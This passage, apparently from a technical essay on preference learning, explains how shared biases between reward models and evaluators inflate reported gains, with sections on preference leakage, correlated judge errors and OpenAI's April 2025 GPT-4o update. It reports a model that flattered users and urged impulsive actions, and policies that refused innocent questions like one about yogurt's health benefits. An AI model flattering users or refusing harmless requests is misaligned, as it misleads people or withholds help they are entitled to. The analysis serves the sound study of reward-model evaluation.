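Skew fell for every feature, so a team that measured only skew would have counted all five as successes. But agreement with people improved by a statistically clear margin only for vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, the reward models' skew was already at or below the human level, and reducing it further seems to have overcorrected. The increases in miscalibration are small enough to be due to chance, but there was no good reason to train the reward models against lists that people liked.

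He et al. used a similar remedy for six suspected biases, which they identified with the help of a language model and did not compare with people's choices. It raised one reward model's score on a test of resistance to such biases from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 74.8%, so the targeted examples account for only about 3 points of the 7.6-point gain.

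One of the six suspected biases is a preference for answers that state how uncertain they are. In the paper's example, a user says that a model's expected accuracy is about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what performance to expect. The plain answer is "around 70%". The supposedly biased answer adds roughly 80% to 90% confidence that the result will be close to this. The example gives no basis for that confidence figure, so a reward model should not reward it. But a user deciding whether a result of 68% is worrying would want to know about the variation between runs, and a reward model trained against all statements of uncertainty could penalise an answer that mentioned it.

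## Circular validation: when training and testing share the same errors

Researchers can plant only the biases they think of. They depend on the final evaluation to catch the rest, but it can't reveal errors that the evaluator also makes. Suppose a reward model overrates confident answers, and the policy trained on it becomes more confident. A judge that also overrates confidence will rate the new answers higher even if they are no better. Validation is circular when, as in this example, the test measure shares its source of error with the training signal.

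It can come about in several ways:

- The same model labels the training pairs and judges the trained policy.
- The judge is related to the labeller, for instance as a later version of it or a model trained on its outputs.
- The "correct" answers in a benchmark come from a model, so a system can score well by repeating that model's mistakes.
- The people who evaluate the policy share a bias with the people who labelled the training pairs. One example is the consistent misreading of "helpful" that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

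The *AlpacaFarm* policy that seemed better to the simulated annotators who had labelled its training pairs, but not to people, is a measured case.

### What a shared bias adds to the result

Let $V$ be the true quality of an answer and $B$ a bias that the training score and the judge have in common, such as a liking for confident answers. Each also has its own random noise, $e$ or $f$:

$$\text{training score } T = V + B + e, \qquad \text{judge's score } J = V + B + f$$

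Suppose the four parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 for $V$, 1 for $B$ and 0.5 for each noise term. If a developer selects answers with a higher training score, each unit gained in $T$ raises true quality and the judge's score by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = \frac{1+1}{2.5} = 0.8$$

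The judge reports twice the real improvement. A judge without the bias would report 0.4 on average.

Each unit gained in training score consists of 0.4 quality, 0.4 bias and 0.2 lucky noise. Any new judge removes the lucky noise, because its own noise is unrelated to $e$. The judge's figure of 0.8 still includes the bias. Because 0.8 is lower than the full unit, the test can appear to have corrected for over-optimism when it has removed only a third of the 0.6 excess.

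Adding test prompts does not correct the judge's bias. Suppose that for every prompt, the developer picks an answer that scores 2 units above average. True quality rises by 0.8, but the judge's scores rise by 1.6. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around the judge's figure runs from about 1.4 to 1.8. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from 1.58 to 1.62, which makes the researchers more confident in the wrong number. Averaging ten judges does not remove the bias either if all ten have it.

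A partly shared bias has a smaller effect. If the judge's bias is the same size and has correlation $c$ with $B$, the judge reports $0.4 + 0.4c$.

In this example the policy improves, but by less than the judge's scores indicate. A shared bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. If one method raises quality by 0.5 and leaves the bias unchanged, while another raises quality by 0.2 and the bias by 0.6, the worse method will show the larger gain in the judge's scores, 0.8 compared with 0.5.

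### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how a judge scores a "student" model when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. Preference leakage occurs when this relationship leads the judge to score the student higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would. They studied three kinds of relationship: the judge and the data generator are the same model, one descends from the other through training, or both belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

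In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a small student model to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. The leakage score for a pair of students is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from both teachers, averaged over the two students. For example, if GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time and Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

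The table gives the scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original pair.

| Judge and data generator | How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Imitated the generator's answers | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers | Imitated the generator's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | Imitated the generator's answers | 8.9% |
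| Same family, different series | Imitated the generator's answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on the generator's labels | 5.2% |
| Same model | Saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt | −2.7% |

The DPO result matters most for preference learning because the student learned from the large model's choices between answers. At 5.2%, it is much smaller than the headline figure of 23.6%, which comes from copying the large model's text. But the DPO experiment used a fixed set of pairs, and the calculation above suggests that the inflation grows as a policy's training score rises.

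Li and colleagues tested three model families at several sizes, and in each family the smallest student had the highest leakage score. The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no safe threshold. The score was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming.

Much of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect is subtler than a judge's preference for text it wrote itself, because the judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers. A small classifier, however, identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

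For GPT-4o and LLaMA, the leakage score was close to zero with both student models. The score compares two judges with each other, so a bias they share cancels out, and a score near zero doesn't show that either judge was unbiased. If both judges overrated GPT-4o's student by ten points, the score would still be zero.

Human labels revealed such a bias in GPT-4 and also provided the best way to reduce it. On comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4 wrongly chose its own students' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of human labels reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Asking it to reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6 points, and a different prompt did not help.

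### Judges from other developers

The low scores for distantly related models are a reason to use a judge from another developer. This should remove the judge's bias toward its own model family's style, but it cannot remove mistakes that different families share, which are common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different developers.

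Shared errors directly affect scores on benchmarks whose answer key comes from a model. Suppose the model that supplies the key is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 60, of which 55 are among those 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same answer on 60% of those, the weaker model gets credit for 9 wrong answers and scores 55 + 9, or 64. At the same rate of agreement, a stronger model that is right on 90 questions, 78 of them among the 80, would score only about 83, so the real gap of 30 points would be measured as about 19. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models as answer keys. Weaker models scored too high, especially those from the same developer, and stronger ones scored too low.

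Panels of judges suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Here $\rho$ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The same measure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel did about as well as its best member on this dataset and worse on two others.

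Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between models from the same developer (0.40).

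In the earlier example, the errors of the training score and the judge have a correlation of 0.67, and the judge's reported gain per unit is 0.8 when the true gain is 0.4. Lowering the correlation to 0.56 would reduce the reported gain only to about 0.74. The comparison is rough, because Hossain and colleagues measured right and wrong verdicts instead of scores.

Some of the correlation between the judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same error. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong, and each judge was right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes. The judges would match about 92% of the labels, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found a similar correlation, so wrong labels alone could in principle explain it. They also found that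 flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this for ten weaker judges, which disagreed with the labels so often that a few wrong labels hardly mattered.

Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for Kohli's results, because the standard was the majority judgment of 100 people. But the judges and the people may have understood the task differently. The judges labeled too many pairs as contradictions, which accounted for about half of the errors shared by all nine. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises a similar possibility. It compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Both kinds may have read the scoring rules too literally or missed conventions that human raters took for granted, but the data could not separate these explanations.

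Models that misunderstand people's preferences in the same way can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed with one another on 73%. None of the prompted models tested matched more than 74% of the human labels. A researcher who replaced one of these judges with the other would have seen similar results but learned little about what people prefer.

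Weaker judges make more independent errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. But the small models were right on just 66% of pairs, and a majority vote of five small models and the six leading ones was less accurate (91.5%) than a majority vote of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure how often the judges err together. As with the corrections for a single judge, this set has to include answers from the policies under test.

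### Faults that an outside reference exposed

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a method for training one policy to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A separate reward model scores each objective. The main experiments used the same reward models to train and evaluate the policies. The researchers then rescored the existing answers with reward models that had not been used in training.

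MAESTRO still did better than the other methods, so it ranked first under both this check and the shared evaluator. Rewards-in-Context, a rival method that learns to reproduce particular scores from the training reward models, did far worse than before.

The new scorers also exposed a fault common to all the methods. When harmlessness had a high weight, policies trained on one dataset refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, and the new one penalised them. The problem did not appear on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was right.

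The original evaluation counted a refusal to discuss yogurt as a success. The refusal is harmless, as the training reward model scored it, but nobody who asks for a harmless assistant wants that answer. The new scorers are also reward models, so they could share other errors with the old ones. In this case, anyone can read the question and the refusal and tell which scorer is closer to what users want.

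People's votes provide a more independent reference. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' scores for various chatbots with the chatbots' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, which are based on such votes. One small model, gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, had a rating of 1216, compared with 1272 for GPT-4o-mini. Those ratings imply that people would prefer the small model's answer to GPT-4o-mini's about 42% of the time. Judging by the mismatch the paper reports, one Skywork reward model's scores gave the small model a win rate of about 79%.

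A language-model judge made a similar mistake. On AlpacaEval, the small model had a win rate of 72.4% against a common baseline, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A team that trained a policy with this reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval could therefore have found two quite different evaluators agreeing when both were wrong about which chatbot people prefer.

The overrated chatbots had all been through preference training. One would expect this if preference training exploits errors that reward models and judges share, though Zhu and colleagues did not establish the cause. Some of the mismatch may also arise because Arena users ask different questions from those in AlpacaEval.

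CHARM uses the votes to correct the reward model. It finds the constant to add to the overrated chatbot's scores so that its win rate matches the Elo ratings, relabels the training pairs with the adjusted scores, and trains the reward model on them. For the Skywork model, this nearly removed the mismatch with GPT-4o-mini and raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 71.5%. Winning answers contained emoji 2.4 times as often as losing ones before the adjustment and 0.6 times as often after it. This happened because the constant made the chatbot that used more emoji lose more often. People voted on whole answers, so their votes don't show that they dislike emoji.

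### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Arena votes don't depend on a reward model's particular errors, but the same things may impress both the voters and the people who label training data. OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because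 people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training also used the thumbs ratings, so if flattery earns a thumbs-up, it raises the reward during training and then improves the test result.

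Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model warned that this one's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

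Circular validation explains only part of this failure. The A/B test shared a bias with the training signal, but the automatic evaluations missed the problem because they did not measure sycophancy well. To address both problems, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let more users try models early and give direct feedback, as it had already announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode. More feedback of the same kind would not have helped much in April, because the users who tried the update had liked it. A user who describes a week of conversations might notice something that a thumbs-up after one answer does not record.

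### When a shared evaluator is legitimate

Using the same evaluator for training and testing is reasonable when researchers claim only that their algorithm optimises a stated target. Lee and colleagues say that each of their objectives is "defined operationally" by its reward model. Those reward models are the right standard for judging which algorithm best balances their scores. A different evaluator would confuse whether the algorithm reached the target with whether the target was a good one. In the shared-bias example, the judge's figure of 0.8 is exactly right if the stated target is $V + B$, but wrong if researchers describe it as a gain in $V$.

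Gold-model experiments rest on a similar argument because the gold model is the target by definition. The errors it shares with the proxy matter when researchers use the result to predict what people would think of the policy.

Papers about algorithms too often describe their results as better alignment with human values. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job and that their developers should share methods, but that one should not replace the other because of Goodhart's law. The table shows which conclusions a higher score can support with each kind of evaluator, if the test is otherwise sound.

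| Evaluator | Wording that the result permits |
|---|---|
| The model that supplied the training signal | "The method raises this model's score." |
| A related model | "The gain does not depend on one exact model." |
| Models from other developers | "Several AI judges prefer the new policy." |
| A model judge, corrected with people's labels on the same policies' answers | "We estimate that people like our annotators would prefer the new policy." |
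| New people who don't know which policy wrote which answer | "These people preferred the new policy's answers." |
| Answer keys, working tests or later outcomes | "The new policy is right more often", or "Its users did better on this outcome." |

The evaluators' errors need to be independent, and a different name or developer is only weak evidence that they are. A paper that uses judges from three developers can support a stronger claim if it also reports how often the judges were wrong about the same human-checked answers.

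New evaluators can share a bias too, so their judgments support claims about what they preferred, not about what was good for them. OpenAI's A/B test correctly showed that a small group of users liked the April update, but OpenAI still had to withdraw it within days.
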